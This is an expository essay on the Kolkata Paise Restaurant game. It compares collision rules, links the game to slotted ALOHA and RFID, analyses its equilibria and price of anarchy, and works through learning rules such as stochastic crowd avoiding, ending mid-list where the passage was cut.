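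### When a collision leaves everyone unserved

The harsher collision rule, under which a restaurant with several customers feeds none of them, has the largest effect. A customer is then fed only if the other N − 1 all choose elsewhere, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). This is 0.5 for two customers, 0.444 for three and 0.387 for ten, and it tends to 1/e, or 0.368, as N grows. In the table of 1,000 restaurants above, the 264 that held a draw now feed nobody.

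*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* uses this rule and accordingly gives 1/e as the result of random choice. It then gives a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for customers who learn. However, the best-known figure of about 0.8 comes from Ghosh and colleagues, whose restaurants feed one customer after a collision. Their customers return to a restaurant with a probability that falls as the previous day's crowd there grows. Random choice under their rule gives 0.63, so their 0.8 should be compared with that baseline rather than with 1/e.

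Their approximate calculation puts one customer in three fifths of the restaurants, two in a fifth and none in the remaining fifth. The fraction of restaurants that serve someone is then 0.8 under the standard rule, but 0.6 if customers who collide all go unfed. So the strategy improves on random choice by 0.17 under the first rule and by about 0.23 under the second. Comparing 0.8 with 0.37, the result for random choice under the second rule, would suggest a gain of 0.43, much of it due to the change of rule.

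The harsher rule, which pays a player only for a choice that nobody else made, dates back to at least 2011, when Sharif and Heydari used it in *Quantum solution to a three player Kolkata restaurant problem using entangled qutrits*. Of the 27 combinations of three players' choices, 12 pay a given player, so choosing at random has an expected payoff of 4/9. *Strategies in Symmetric Kolkata Restaurant Problem* (2012) uses the same rule and baseline.

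Sharif and Heydari let the players share entangled particles, whose measurements give correlated results without any messages between the players. The expected payoff rises to 2/3, which is a 50% increase under their rule. But in the standard game, three players choosing at random without entangled particles already expect more, 19/27 or about 0.704.

The quantum players also do better under the standard rule, but by a smaller margin. Their method produces nine equally likely outcomes. In six, all three players choose different restaurants, and in the other three, they all choose the same one. If a restaurant feeds one player when all three choose it, each player's expected payoff is 7/9, about 11% more than 19/27.

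Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, avoid the confusion by giving their game a different name. In that game a player wins only by picking a chair that nobody else picks, and there are more players than chairs. The paper describes the Kolkata game as related but different. It would help if other authors also used separate names, or at least stated the collision rule next to the result.

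### The same figure in radio

The harsher rule applies in slotted ALOHA, a radio protocol that *Modern Random Access for Satellite Communications* (2017) credits to Roberts. Many transmitters share a channel divided into time slots, each long enough for one packet of data. Transmitters choose slots independently, and if two packets are sent in the same slot, both are lost. The slots correspond to the restaurants and the packets to the customers.

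With an average of λ packets per slot, the share of slots that carry a packet successfully is λe^(−λ). *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) gives the maximum as 1/e, or 0.3679, at λ = 1. The older version of ALOHA had no slots, so a packet could collide with any other that started up to one packet length before or after it. This doubles the time in which a collision can happen and halves the maximum to about 0.18.

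When a collision still feeds one person, adding customers keeps raising the share of restaurants in use, to 0.86 at λ = 2. When a collision feeds nobody, the share falls to 0.27 at the same λ, because the newcomers mostly prevent meals that others would have had. In a radio network, this can lead to a spiral, since packets that collide must be sent again, which adds to the load and causes more collisions. The restaurants avoid this because a labourer who misses lunch one day still wants only one lunch the next.

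Akyıldız, Gooty and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Tag Collision Recovery in UHF-RFID Using Self-Attention Decoding*, study a system that is almost exactly the Kolkata game. A reader scans battery-free tags on goods, and each tag replies in one of K time slots, chosen at random. A conventional reader discards any slot with two or more replies, so it gets at most 0.368 tags per slot. Akyıldız and colleagues trained a neural network to separate up to four overlapping replies. If the reader then acknowledges one tag from each such slot, it is in effect using the standard restaurant rule.

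At one tag per slot, this switch would raise the share of useful slots from 0.37 to 0.63. Because collisions now do little harm, putting more tags in each slot can raise the share further. For a reader that can separate four replies, the theoretical maximum is 0.817, at about 2.2 tags per slot, and the trained network reached 0.815. At that load only about 37% of the tags get through in any one round, but the rest can reply again in the next, so the engineers can aim to maximise the use of slots. The customers of the Kolkata game would prefer a larger share of customers to be served, even if fewer restaurants were used.

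## Is random choice an equilibrium, and what does it cost?

When all customers follow the same rule and have no memory, choosing every restaurant with equal probability fills the most restaurants. If the restaurants are identical, this is an equilibrium, because no customer can gain by breaking the rule alone. If some restaurants are better, customers have a reason to favour them, and in the resulting equilibrium fewer than 63% of the restaurants serve anyone.

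### The game for a single day

In the ranked game, a meal at restaurant k is worth u_k, from u_1 at the best restaurant to u_N at the worst. If n customers choose restaurant k, each expects u_k/n. Chakrabarti and colleagues require the best meal to be worth less than twice the worst (u_1 < 2u_N).

Under that condition, the pure Nash equilibria are exactly the N! efficient outcomes, as they are with identical restaurants. The proof has two halves.

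1. Every efficient outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose all customers are at different restaurants and Chandan is at restaurant k. Wherever he moves, he finds exactly one other customer, so he expects at most u_1/2. That is less than u_N, and so less than the u_k he already has.
2. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If two customers share a restaurant, some other restaurant is empty, because there are as many restaurants as customers. A customer who shares expects at most u_1/2 and could get at least u_N by moving to the empty one.

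It follows that a customer who knew where everyone else was going would always pick the best empty restaurant and never join a crowd.

Both halves depend on the condition u_1 < 2u_N. If the best meal is worth more than twice the worst, none of the N! efficient outcomes is an equilibrium, because the customer at restaurant N would rather share restaurant 1. With two customers and meals worth 3 and 1, both go to restaurant 1 and expect 1.5 each, while a customer who moved would get only 1. Restaurant 2 never serves a meal, so together they get 3 of the 4 available units of value.

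The waste grows with the number of customers. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) has an example with n players, one prize worth n + 1 and n − 1 prizes worth 1 each. All the players choose the large prize because an equal share of it, (n + 1)/n, is more than 1. Together they collect n + 1 out of a possible 2n. With 100 customers, they collect 101 out of a possible 200 and leave 99 restaurants empty.

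Under this condition, a customer prefers a guaranteed lunch at the worst restaurant to an even chance of lunch at the best. That is easy to believe of a hungry labourer, but less obvious for hospitals, which Ghosh and colleagues give as another example of the game, because a patient may think the best hospital is worth the risk.

### Random choice among identical restaurants

Suppose the restaurants are identical and all the other customers choose at random with equal probabilities. Amit then has the same chance of eating wherever he goes, 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, so he can't gain by changing his strategy. Random choice is therefore a mixed equilibrium. It is the only symmetric one because, if everybody followed the same rule favouring some restaurants, each customer would have a better chance of eating at one of the others and would want to switch.

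Amit has no positive reason to randomise in this equilibrium, though. While the others randomise, he loses nothing by going to restaurant 7 every day. He does worse only if Bela also settles on restaurant 7.

Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, study the same kind of game with animals choosing among patches of food. They point out that a symmetric equilibrium doesn't require any individual to randomise. If each round draws its players from a large population, each member can always choose the same patch, provided that the right proportion of the population chooses each one. This works less well for the labourers of Kolkata, because the same people come back each day and their fixed choices would produce the same collisions.

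Among rules that all customers share, equal probabilities also fill the most restaurants on average. If every customer picks restaurant k with probability p_k, the expected value of f is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_k)^N over all restaurants. This function is concave in p_k, so a little extra probability adds less to f at a restaurant that is already popular.

With three customers, for example, choosing the restaurants with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives f = 2/3. Equal probabilities give 19/27, or 0.704.

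This limit also applies if all customers see the same signal. They could follow a different rule on each day of the week, but on any particular Tuesday they would still draw independently from the same probabilities, so the average f could not exceed 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N. To exceed this limit, customers have to differ from one another, for instance in what they remember of the day before.

### When the restaurants are ranked

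Now suppose that the meals differ in value and that all customers choose restaurants with the same probabilities. Let x_k be the expected number of customers at restaurant k. The x_k average 1 because there are as many customers as restaurants. When there are many of both, a customer who goes to restaurant k eats with probability approximately (1 − e^(−x_k))/x_k.

In equilibrium, all the restaurants that attract customers must offer the same expected payoff, or customers would switch from the worse to the better. So there is a number c such that

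u_k(1 − e^(−x_k))/x_k = c

at every restaurant with customers, and u_k ≤ c at any restaurant that nobody chooses.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses the version of this game with any finite number of players. The players are producers who use the same AI tool to make content. Those who make the same type of content split the demand for it, just as customers at one restaurant split the chance of a meal. Raghavan proves that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium.

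A customer's chance of eating falls as the crowd at a restaurant grows, so a better restaurant must have a larger crowd to offer the same expected payoff. Customers therefore choose restaurants with unequal probabilities, which lowers the fraction of restaurants filled, f, below 63%.

For example, in a large city where half the meals are worth 3 and half are worth 2, the condition gives an average of 1.48 customers at each better restaurant and 0.52 at each worse one. The table compares this with three alternatives.

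| | Customers per better restaurant | Customers per worse restaurant | Average f | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 1.48 | 0.52 | 58.8% | 1.56 |
| Common rule with the highest payoff | 1.20 | 0.80 | 62.5% | 1.60 |
| Equal probabilities | 1 | 1 | 63.2% | 1.58 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.50 |

A meal worth 50% more attracts nearly three times as many customers. The response is this strong because there is only one customer per restaurant on average. Raghavan shows that as the number of players grows and the number of options stays fixed, the number of people choosing each option becomes proportional to its value, so a meal worth 50% more would attract 50% more people.

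In equilibrium, customers overcrowd the better restaurants because some of the meals they win would otherwise have gone to other customers. If Amit wins a draw against Bela, he gets a meal she would have eaten, and the city is no better off. He adds a meal only when he arrives at a restaurant that would have been empty.

The common rule with the highest payoff equalises the amount an extra customer adds to the total payoff, u_k·e^(−x_k), across restaurants, whereas the equilibrium equalises each customer's own expected payoff. Raghavan proves that the equilibrium is never more spread out than the payoff-maximising rule, whatever the values. In his example with two players and options worth 3 and 2, each player chooses the better option with probability 4/5 in equilibrium, although 3/5 would be best for both.

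Some restaurants may never get customers. Suppose 70% of the meals are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.01, which satisfies the Kolkata condition. If everybody chooses at random among the better restaurants, each of those restaurants expects 1.43 customers, and a customer's expected payoff is 1.06. That is more than the 1.01 a customer would get by going alone to one of the others, so three in ten restaurants never serve a meal, and f is 53%. The minimum f for rankings that satisfy the condition is just under 50%.

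### Choosing in proportion to rank

A simpler way for customers to favour good restaurants is to choose each one with a probability proportional to its rank, which fills 56.8% of all restaurants. Ghosh and colleagues report 58% because they pair good restaurants with bad ones and treat every pair with customers as if it had exactly two, when some have one and others have four or five. Each pair attracts two customers on average, and they calculate that 86% of pairs get at least one. They multiply this by 67%, the average share of a pair's restaurants that is filled when two customers choose between them.

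In the general formula, customers choose a restaurant with probability proportional to a power of its rank. The fraction of restaurants that get customers, f, falls as the power increases, and is about 0.50 when the power is 2.

The rank-proportional rule is never an equilibrium of the Kolkata game. Suppose everyone except Amit follows it. At the best restaurant, he would face two rivals on average and have a 43% chance of eating, so his expected payoff would be 0.43u_1. At the restaurant everybody ranks last, he would almost certainly be alone and get u_N, which is more than 0.5u_1, so he should go there.

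The rule can be an equilibrium only if the best meal is worth 2.31 times the worst, which the condition u_1 < 2u_N excludes. Customers who follow the rule therefore care about quality but give too little weight to crowding. If values ran evenly from 1 to 2, customers who took crowding fully into account would fill about 59% of the restaurants.

### The price of anarchy

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. Dividing the optimum by the equilibrium gives 1 when the players lose nothing by deciding for themselves, and more than 1 when they lose something. Here the social optimum is the total value of all N meals.

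Vetta proved in 2002 that any Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games achieves at least half the optimum, up to an additive term (as restated by Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016, in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*). The main requirement is that an extra player adds less when more players are already there. The restaurants meet it because the first customer adds a meal and later ones add nothing.

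*Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) gives a short proof for players who search boxes, and the argument carries over to restaurants:

1. Let E be the expected value of the meals eaten in some equilibrium, and O the value of all the meals. The customers' payoffs add up to E.
2. Give each customer a different restaurant, as a planner would. If Bela left her equilibrium strategy and went to her assigned restaurant k, she would get u_k whenever nobody else was there. Her expected payoff would therefore be at least u_k times the chance that restaurant k is empty in equilibrium.
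3. Because she can't gain by switching, her equilibrium payoff is at least that large. Adding up over all customers, E is at least the expected value of the uneaten meals, which is O − E.
4. So E is at least half of O.

The proof doesn't use the condition u_1 < 2u_N, and without that condition the loss can come close to the limit. *Assignment Games with Conflicts* (2013) gives the price of anarchy as 2 − 1/m when players split the value of m machines. The restaurant game reaches this figure when one meal is worth N and each of the others is worth 1. If all N customers go to the best restaurant, each expects 1 and has no reason to leave, so together they get N out of a possible 2N − 1.

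Under the Kolkata condition, the symmetric equilibrium does better than the theorem guarantees. In a large city, the equal-payoff condition ties the size of each restaurant's crowd to the value of its meal, and the limit on u_1/u_N restricts how uneven the crowds can be. For every possible ranking, customers get between 61% and 64% of the value that a planner would deliver, so the optimal value divided by the equilibrium value lies between about 1.57 and 1.63. The share falls to 61% when about 45% of the meals are worth nearly twice as much as the rest.

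Very little of this loss comes from selfishness. In the city with meals worth 3 and 2, customers get an average of 2.50 each under the planner, 1.60 under the best common rule and 1.56 in equilibrium. Customers who cared only about the total, but still had to follow one rule without memory, would recover about 4% of the gap between the equilibrium and the planner. The rest of the gap exists because identical customers can't tell who should go where.

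Collet and Korman therefore compare the equilibrium with the best common rule instead of with the planner. They prove that the two always match under only one treatment of collisions, in which a player who arrives alone gets the full value and players who collide get nothing. For two customers with meals worth 3 and 2, replacing equal sharing with this harsher treatment lowers the equilibrium probability of choosing the better meal from 0.8 to 0.6, which is Raghavan's optimum.

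However, their measure counts a site as covered if anyone visits it. That suits one of their examples, a research foundation that wants somebody working on every important topic. It doesn't suit the restaurants under the harsher rule, which wastes a meal when more than one customer arrives. That rule would cut the average payoff from 1.56 to 0.90 in the city with meals worth 3 and 2.

### Why pure and mixed equilibria disagree

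If only pure equilibria count, the price of anarchy in the Kolkata game is 1, because every pure equilibrium serves every meal. Random choice among identical restaurants is also an equilibrium, and it gives a ratio of 1/0.632, or 1.58. The pure-equilibrium analysis shows that customers who have already sorted out who goes where would not switch, but it doesn't explain how they sorted it out.

Collet and Korman argue that large groups should be judged by their symmetric equilibria, because the number of pure equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players and settling on one takes coordination that may be impossible or require too much effort. This is convincing for strangers who meet once, but weaker for customers who return every day, since they build up different histories and could use them to tell themselves apart.

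There are also equilibria between the two extremes. Suppose the restaurants are identical and 500 of 1,000 customers each have a different regular restaurant, while the other 500 choose at random among the remaining 500 restaurants. A regular who switched would give up a certain meal. A customer without a regular restaurant has a 63% chance of eating, which would fall to 50% if they went to a regular's restaurant instead. Nobody gains by changing, and f is about 82%.

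The same reasoning works for any number of regulars, so the game has equilibria with f almost anywhere from 63% to 100%. The number of customers who eat in equilibrium therefore depends on how many have a restaurant to themselves.

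## Can customers do better by learning from their own experience?

With no planner to assign regular restaurants, customers have to learn from experience where to go. A daily customer knows at least whether he ate yesterday, how many people were at his restaurant, and how everyone ranks the restaurants. Some rules that use only these facts do much better than random choice, and others do much worse.

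### Rules that backfire

Chakrabarti and colleagues, who defined the standard game, tried two ways of learning, and both lowered f. In the first, a customer who ate yesterday goes to the best restaurant today, and everyone else picks at random among the other restaurants.

If a share f of the customers ate yesterday, all of them now crowd into restaurant 1, which feeds one. The remaining share, 1 − f, spreads over the other restaurants, so each expects 1 − f arrivals instead of 1. The share of restaurants in use is then 1 − e^(−(1 − f)), and it stops changing when

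f = 1 − e^(−(1 − f)),

which gives f = 0.43. If everyone chooses at random on the first day, f goes from 63% to 31%, 50%, 39% and 45%, in swings that shrink towards 43%. A simulation of 1,000 customers over a million days gave the same average.

Once f settles, about 430 of the 1,000 customers compete for one meal at restaurant 1 each day. Anyone who noticed this would stop going there, so the result is evidence against this rule but not against learning in general.

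Under the second rule, a customer who ate yesterday picks at random among the better restaurants, and one who missed out picks among yesterday's restaurant and the worse ones. A customer who misses out at the worst restaurant therefore returns there until he gets a meal.

Chakrabarti and colleagues report f = 0.5 for this rule. They argue that reversing the rule gives the same problem with the ranking upside down, and infer that f = 1 − f. The symmetry implies that both versions feed the same number of people, but not that f = 1 − f. The bell curve they found around 0.5 is better evidence for their result than this argument.

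Ghosh and colleagues (2010) let customers switch between two habits: ignoring the ranking, and choosing each restaurant with probability proportional to its rank. A customer changes habit after missing lunch a set number of days in a row. The share of customers with each habit settles at a level that doesn't depend on how they started. But neither habit depends on where anyone went yesterday, so customers still choose independently and f can't exceed 63%. If half the customers follow each habit, f is about 62%.

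### Stochastic crowd avoiding

The same 2010 paper introduced a rule that works better, stochastic crowd avoiding. A customer who was one of n people at a restaurant yesterday returns with probability 1/n and otherwise goes to another restaurant at random. Someone who was alone always returns, and someone who was there with one other customer returns half the time. The rule is the same whether or not the customer ate. About 80% of the restaurants then serve someone each day.

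On average, one of the n customers returns and n − 1 leave. Only one of the n ate, so the same number, n − 1, missed lunch. Across the city, the number of people who move therefore matches the number of empty restaurants. But they don't know which restaurants are empty, and only about a fifth of them find one.

Ghosh and colleagues explain the 80% with a balance argument. Assume that there are 1,000 restaurants and 1,000 customers, and that no restaurant ever gets more than two customers. There must then be as many empty restaurants as restaurants with two customers. Suppose that 200 are empty, 600 have one customer and 200 have two.

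1. The 600 lone customers all return.
2. Of the 400 customers in pairs, 200 leave.
3. A fifth of the restaurants are empty, so 40 of these 200 find an empty one and fill it.
4. In a quarter of the pairs, both customers leave, which empties 50 restaurants. People leaving other restaurants refill 10 of these, so 40 stay empty.

Forty restaurants fill and forty become empty, so the number of empty restaurants stays the same from day to day. In general, if a fraction a of all restaurants is empty, a fraction a² of all restaurants fills and a fraction (a/4)(1 − a) becomes empty. These are equal when a = 1/5.

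The argument ignores crowds of three or more, which occurred at no more than about 3% of restaurants in the simulations. Repeating the calculation with crowds of every size gives f = 0.797, almost exactly the 0.796 that Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues quote for this rule in *Phase transitions in crowd dynamics of resource allocation* (2011).

The rule works quickly in cities of very different sizes. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* does not give the number of customers in its simulations of crowd avoiding, but *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* covers cities of 100 to 51,200 customers, with about 30 runs for each size. At every size, the utilisation fraction settled near 0.80 after about eight days. Individual customers never settle, since a fifth of them move every day.

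Sinha and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, also tested the rule on a square grid of restaurants, where a customer who leaves one can only go to one of the four next to it. This raised f from about 0.80 to 0.84, but f took 12 days to settle instead of five. Labourers on foot would probably have moved between neighbouring restaurants too.

### Leaving a crowd less often

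Sinha and Chakrabarti's main result concerns a family of rules in which a customer in a crowd of n returns with probability n^(−α). Setting α to 1 gives stochastic crowd avoiding, and smaller values make customers less likely to leave. In a crowd of two, each customer returns 50% of the time if α = 1, 71% if α = 0.5 and 93% if α = 0.1. If α is 0, nobody ever moves, and f stays at 63%, its value on the first day, when customers choose at random.

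For values just above 0, f eventually gets close to 100%. A restaurant becomes empty only when everyone leaves it on the same day. If each customer in a pair leaves with probability ε, both leave with probability ε². Halving ε therefore halves the number of people looking for an empty restaurant, but it cuts the rate at which pairs empty restaurants to a quarter.

Replacing 1/2 with ε in the balance argument gives ε/(2(1 + ε²)) as the share of empty restaurants. This is 20% for ordinary crowd avoiding and about 3% for α = 0.1.

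The drawback of a smaller α is that f takes longer to settle. Sinha and Chakrabarti simulated up to 4,000 customers for as many as 500,000 days and found that the share of empty restaurants scales as α^0.80 and the convergence time as α^(−1.18). Reducing α tenfold therefore leaves about a sixth as many restaurants empty, but f takes 15 times as long to settle. They interpret this as a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour like the freezing of water, with its critical point just above α = 0. As α falls towards that point, f approaches 1, but the convergence time grows without limit.

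The exponent of 0.80 may not hold for very small α, where the balance formula makes the empty share proportional to α. Between α = 1 and α = 0.1, however, the formula and the simulations both give a sixfold drop in the empty share. *Achieving Maximum Utilization*, which Sinha and Chakrabarti wrote with Biswas, summarises the earlier results with exponents of 1 for both the empty share and the convergence time.

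Customers can also leave too readily. Sinha and Chakrabarti tried a second rule, in which anyone in a crowd returns with a fixed probability p, whatever the crowd's size. When p was 0.05, so nearly everyone in a crowd left, f settled at only 0.69, within about two days.

### Returning after a meal

Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti then tried a variant they call greedy crowd avoiding, in which the customer who ate always returns to the same restaurant and the others there follow the old rule. A restaurant that has served someone can never become empty again, so f never falls and eventually reaches 1. In simulations of up to 6,400 customers, this took about eN days, or 2.7 days per customer.

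Their explanation for e is loose. They take the reciprocal of 1/e, the probability that a restaurant gets exactly one customer under random choice. Working out how long the last few searches take gives a firmer estimate. When only one customer still has no place, he is sharing a restaurant with the customer who ate. He leaves every second day on average and each time has one chance in N − 1 of finding the empty restaurant, so his search takes about 2N days. When k customers are searching for k empty restaurants, the next success takes about 2N/k² days.

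These add up to about 3.3N days on average. The last search sometimes takes very long, which raises the average, but half of all runs finish within 2.7N days, in line with the simulations. A city of 1,000 customers would typically need seven and a half years.

For most of that time, few customers go hungry. In a run with 50 customers, even the least lucky customer had eaten on about 85% of the days by the time f reached 1.

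### Is 80% the limit?

Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti conclude that customers who remember only yesterday's crowd at their own restaurant can achieve at most about 80% in a short time. They offer this as a compromise, because the rules that reach 100% take too long. They acknowledge that the claim comes from simulation and that they have no theoretical argument for it.

Their own results contradict the claim. They report that for small α the convergence time grows as 1/α and does not depend on N. Customers with a small fixed α therefore pass 80% in the same number of days in a town as in a megacity.

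The table shows how long this takes. Its figures come from a new calculation, not the published simulations. The calculation starts with customers in a large city choosing restaurants at random on the first day, then tracks the average share of restaurants with no customers, one customer, two customers and so on each day.

| What customers do | f after 7 days | f after 14 days | f eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
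| Crowd avoiding (α = 1) | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Return with probability n^(−0.5) | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Return with probability n^(−0.25) | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| Greedy crowd avoiding | 85% | 91% | 100% |
| Return after a meal, otherwise go elsewhere | 90% | 94% | 100% |

With α = 0.5, customers do about as well as ordinary crowd avoiders in the first few days and better after that, so there is little reason to prefer α = 1. Greedy crowd avoiding passes 80% on the fourth day after the random start.

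The rule in the last row is even simpler. A customer who ate returns to the same restaurant, and one who didn't picks another at random. If a share w of the restaurants is empty, the same share of customers didn't eat and will choose again the next day. The probability that none of them chooses a given empty restaurant is e^(−w), so the empty share falls to w·e^(−w). It reaches 10% within a week and 1% after about three months, whatever the size of the city.

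The rule also needs less information than crowd avoiding, because customers don't have to know how many others came. This matters in computing, where many clients may send jobs to servers that each handle one job at a time, and each client learns only whether its own request succeeded.

Full use still takes longer in a larger city, because under this rule the last hungry customer needs N days on average to find the one empty restaurant. Only the last few places take that long to fill, so the city reaches 90% or even 99% use sooner. In 2010, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether f has an upper limit below 1 when customers decide independently by a random rule. These rules show that there is no such limit when the restaurants are identical.

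### Would customers follow these rules?

A rule can fill many restaurants even though each customer would rather break it. Suppose everyone follows stochastic crowd avoiding, and Amit and Bela went to the same restaurant yesterday. The comparison of Amit's options below is also a new calculation.

- **If he stays**, Bela leaves half the time and he eats for certain. The other half, they share and he has an even chance. Altogether, he eats with probability 0.75.
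- **If he moves**, he has a 20% chance of picking an empty restaurant, where he eats, and a 60% chance of picking one with a lone customer, where his chance is 1/2. At the remaining restaurants, which had two customers yesterday, his chance averages 0.58. Altogether, he eats with probability 0.62.

Other customers who are moving may also turn up, which lowers the two figures to about 0.69 and 0.57. Amit and Bela both still do better by staying. This holds for every value of α once f has settled.

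But if nobody ever left, f would stay at 63%. A customer in a permanent pair would eat every second day, and could raise his chance to 63% by trying a random restaurant. So never leaving isn't an equilibrium, and neither is leaving half the time. Amit and Bela are much like the drivers in Chicken, since each hopes the other will give way. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues likewise note that it can be rational to wait in a crowded restaurant if you expect the others to leave.

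The problem disappears if customers use yesterday's draw to decide who leaves. Suppose Amit got the meal and Bela didn't, and everyone returns to a restaurant if they ate there and otherwise goes elsewhere. Ignoring newcomers, Amit will be alone if he returns, so he should. If Bela returned, she would meet him and have a 1/2 chance of eating. If she moves, she has a 1/2 chance at any occupied restaurant and is certain to eat at an empty one, so she should leave as long as any restaurants are empty. Newcomers lower all these chances but don't change their order.

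Thinking further ahead doesn't change a customer's choice, because only whether he ate carries over to the next day. The rule is therefore an equilibrium in a large city with identical restaurants. The draw settles the contest between customers, as prior residence does in Hawk-Dove.

The rule is less secure if the restaurants are ranked. Suppose that the best meal is worth 10 and the worst 8, and that Chandan has the worst restaurant to himself. He could go to the best one and challenge whoever eats there. Half the time he would lose the draw and miss lunch that day. He would then have to displace someone elsewhere, and would miss one more lunch on average before he succeeded. A challenge therefore means missing about one lunch on average, in return for an even chance of eating at the best restaurant every day until someone challenges him. A patient customer might well take that gamble. If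 many did, they would crowd the top restaurants again, which is the instability that Chakrabarti and colleagues assumed from the start.

### With more restaurants than customers

Crowd avoiding never settles in the standard game, but it can when there are enough spare restaurants. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues studied the rule with fewer customers than restaurants, all of the same quality. In simulations with a million restaurants and 1,000 starting arrangements, they found a sharp threshold at 0.75 customers per restaurant. Below it, every customer ended up alone at a restaurant and stopped moving, while above it customers kept colliding indefinitely.

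The threshold follows from what happens to a single pair when everyone else is alone. Both customers stay with probability 1/4, which leaves the pair in place. On average, one customer leaves, and with λ customers per restaurant, he lands at an occupied restaurant with probability λ and forms a new pair there. Each pair therefore leads to an average of 1/4 + λ pairs the next day. This is less than one when λ is below 3/4, so the pairs die out, and above that threshold they multiply.

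In *Stochastic Learning in Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha (2022) extrapolated from simulations with up to 32,000 restaurants and estimated the threshold at 0.74 ± 0.01, which agrees with the earlier result.

The 2011 paper by Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues also examines patience, meaning the fixed probability p that a customer in a crowd stays. The threshold becomes (1 + p)/2 customers per restaurant. If crowded customers always leave, they settle only when there are fewer than 50 customers per 100 restaurants. If they stay 90% of the time, they settle with up to 95.

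Customers can even settle sooner by leaving crowded restaurants less often. With 80 customers per 100 restaurants, people who stay 60% of the time are exactly at the threshold and don't settle in any practical time. If they stay 70% of the time, the number of pairs falls by a factor of e about every 33 days. This takes 25 days at 80%, which is the quickest, and 57 days at 95%. Physicists call this the faster-is-slower effect, and it happens because people who rush to leave a crowd create new crowds elsewhere.

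The problem arises because customers move at the same time. The paper reports that if they move one at a time, they settle whenever there are at least as many restaurants as customers. The only customer left in a restaurant then has no reason to leave, so no restaurant ever empties.

Customers who return to a restaurant where they got a meal, and otherwise try another, get the same benefit while still choosing simultaneously. Each pair then leads to λ pairs the next day, so the pairs die out if there are more restaurants than customers. With 80 customers per 100 restaurants, the number of pairs falls by a factor of e every four and a half days.

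## What changes when everyone can see which restaurants were empty?

The rules in the last section used only what customers learn at their own restaurants. In the early papers on the Kolkata game, every customer also knows how many people went to each restaurant on past days. Depending on how customers use this information, the utilisation fraction f can fall to 46%, or every restaurant can be full after about a week.

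### Avoiding every restaurant used yesterday

The obvious way to use the list, going somewhere that was empty, works poorly when everyone does it. In *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits*, Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009) simulated 1,000 customers over a million evenings, with each customer picking at random among the restaurants that had no visitors the evening before. On average, only 46% of the restaurants served anyone each evening.

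If a share f of the restaurants was in use yesterday, today's N customers all choose among the other (1 − f)N. That is 1/(1 − f) customers per available restaurant, and under random choice a share 1 − e^(−1/(1 − f)) of those restaurants serves someone. The fraction stops changing when

f = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−1/(1 − f))),

which gives f = 0.457. If customers choose at random on the first day, f goes from 63% to 34%, 51%, 42% and 47%, and the swings die out.

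Under this rule, no restaurant can be in use two days in a row, so the values of f on consecutive days add up to at most 1. Even a planner who had to obey the rule could fill at most half the restaurants on average.

Customers also have a good reason to break it. If everybody else avoids the restaurants that had customers yesterday, Amit can return to the one he visited and eat there alone.

### Following or avoiding the crowd

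The same paper has a formula that also covers weaker avoidance. When customers ignore the ranking, the probability of choosing a restaurant is proportional to e^(−n/T), where n is the number of customers there yesterday and T measures how little customers care about crowds. A very large T gives random choice, and a T close to 0 gives strict avoidance.

No value of T can raise f above 63%, because customers who apply the same formula to the same list all choose with the same probabilities. Such customers fill the most restaurants when they are equally likely to choose each one, which gives 63%.

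Chakrabarti and colleagues tried two gentler rules, and this limit applies to both. When customers follow the crowd, they choose a restaurant with probability (q + r)/(N(1 + r)), where q is yesterday's crowd there and r is a constant. This is the same as copying a randomly chosen customer from yesterday with probability 1/(1 + r), and otherwise choosing a restaurant at random. They report that f approaches 0.63 as r becomes large and yesterday's crowd stops mattering. A calculation for a large city gives 0.58 at r = 1 and 0.31 at r = 0.1.

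The crowd-avoiding rule replaces each probability p with 1 − p, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under this rule, f was about 0.63 for every r. Customers who follow it hardly avoid crowds, because the weights 1 − p are nearly equal. With 1,000 restaurants and r = 1, a restaurant that had five customers yesterday gets a weight of 0.997, and one that had none gets 0.9995.

### Coming back once

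Yesterday's draw served some customers and not others, so customers can now behave differently from one another and fill more than 63% of the restaurants. Under the rule that Chakrabarti and colleagues call one-period repetition, a customer who eats at a restaurant returns there the next day, while a customer who misses out tries a restaurant that was vacant.

Suppose a share x of the customers is making a return visit today. The other 1 − x choose at random among the remaining restaurants and fill 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of them. Tomorrow's return visitors are the people who found a place today by choosing at random, so when x is steady, x = (1 − x)(1 − 1/e), which gives x = 0.387. Returning customers and those choosing at random each fill 38.7% of the restaurants, so f is 0.77, which matches the simulation.

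The calculation doesn't quite match the published rule, which sends a customer who has eaten twice to the best restaurant on the third day. The calculation assumes he searches along with everybody else. If all such customers went to the best restaurant, and those who missed out tried only restaurants that were empty the day before, f would settle at about 56%.

### Staying for good

If customers keep their places after the second meal, every restaurant fills up. Everyone who ate returns to the same restaurant every day, and everyone who missed out picks at random among the restaurants that were empty. There are always as many hungry customers as empty restaurants, so each day repeats the standard game on a smaller scale and leaves about 1/e of the hungry customers without a meal. With 1,000 customers, about 368 go without on the first day, then 135, 50, 18, 7, 2 or 3, and 1 on the following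 days.

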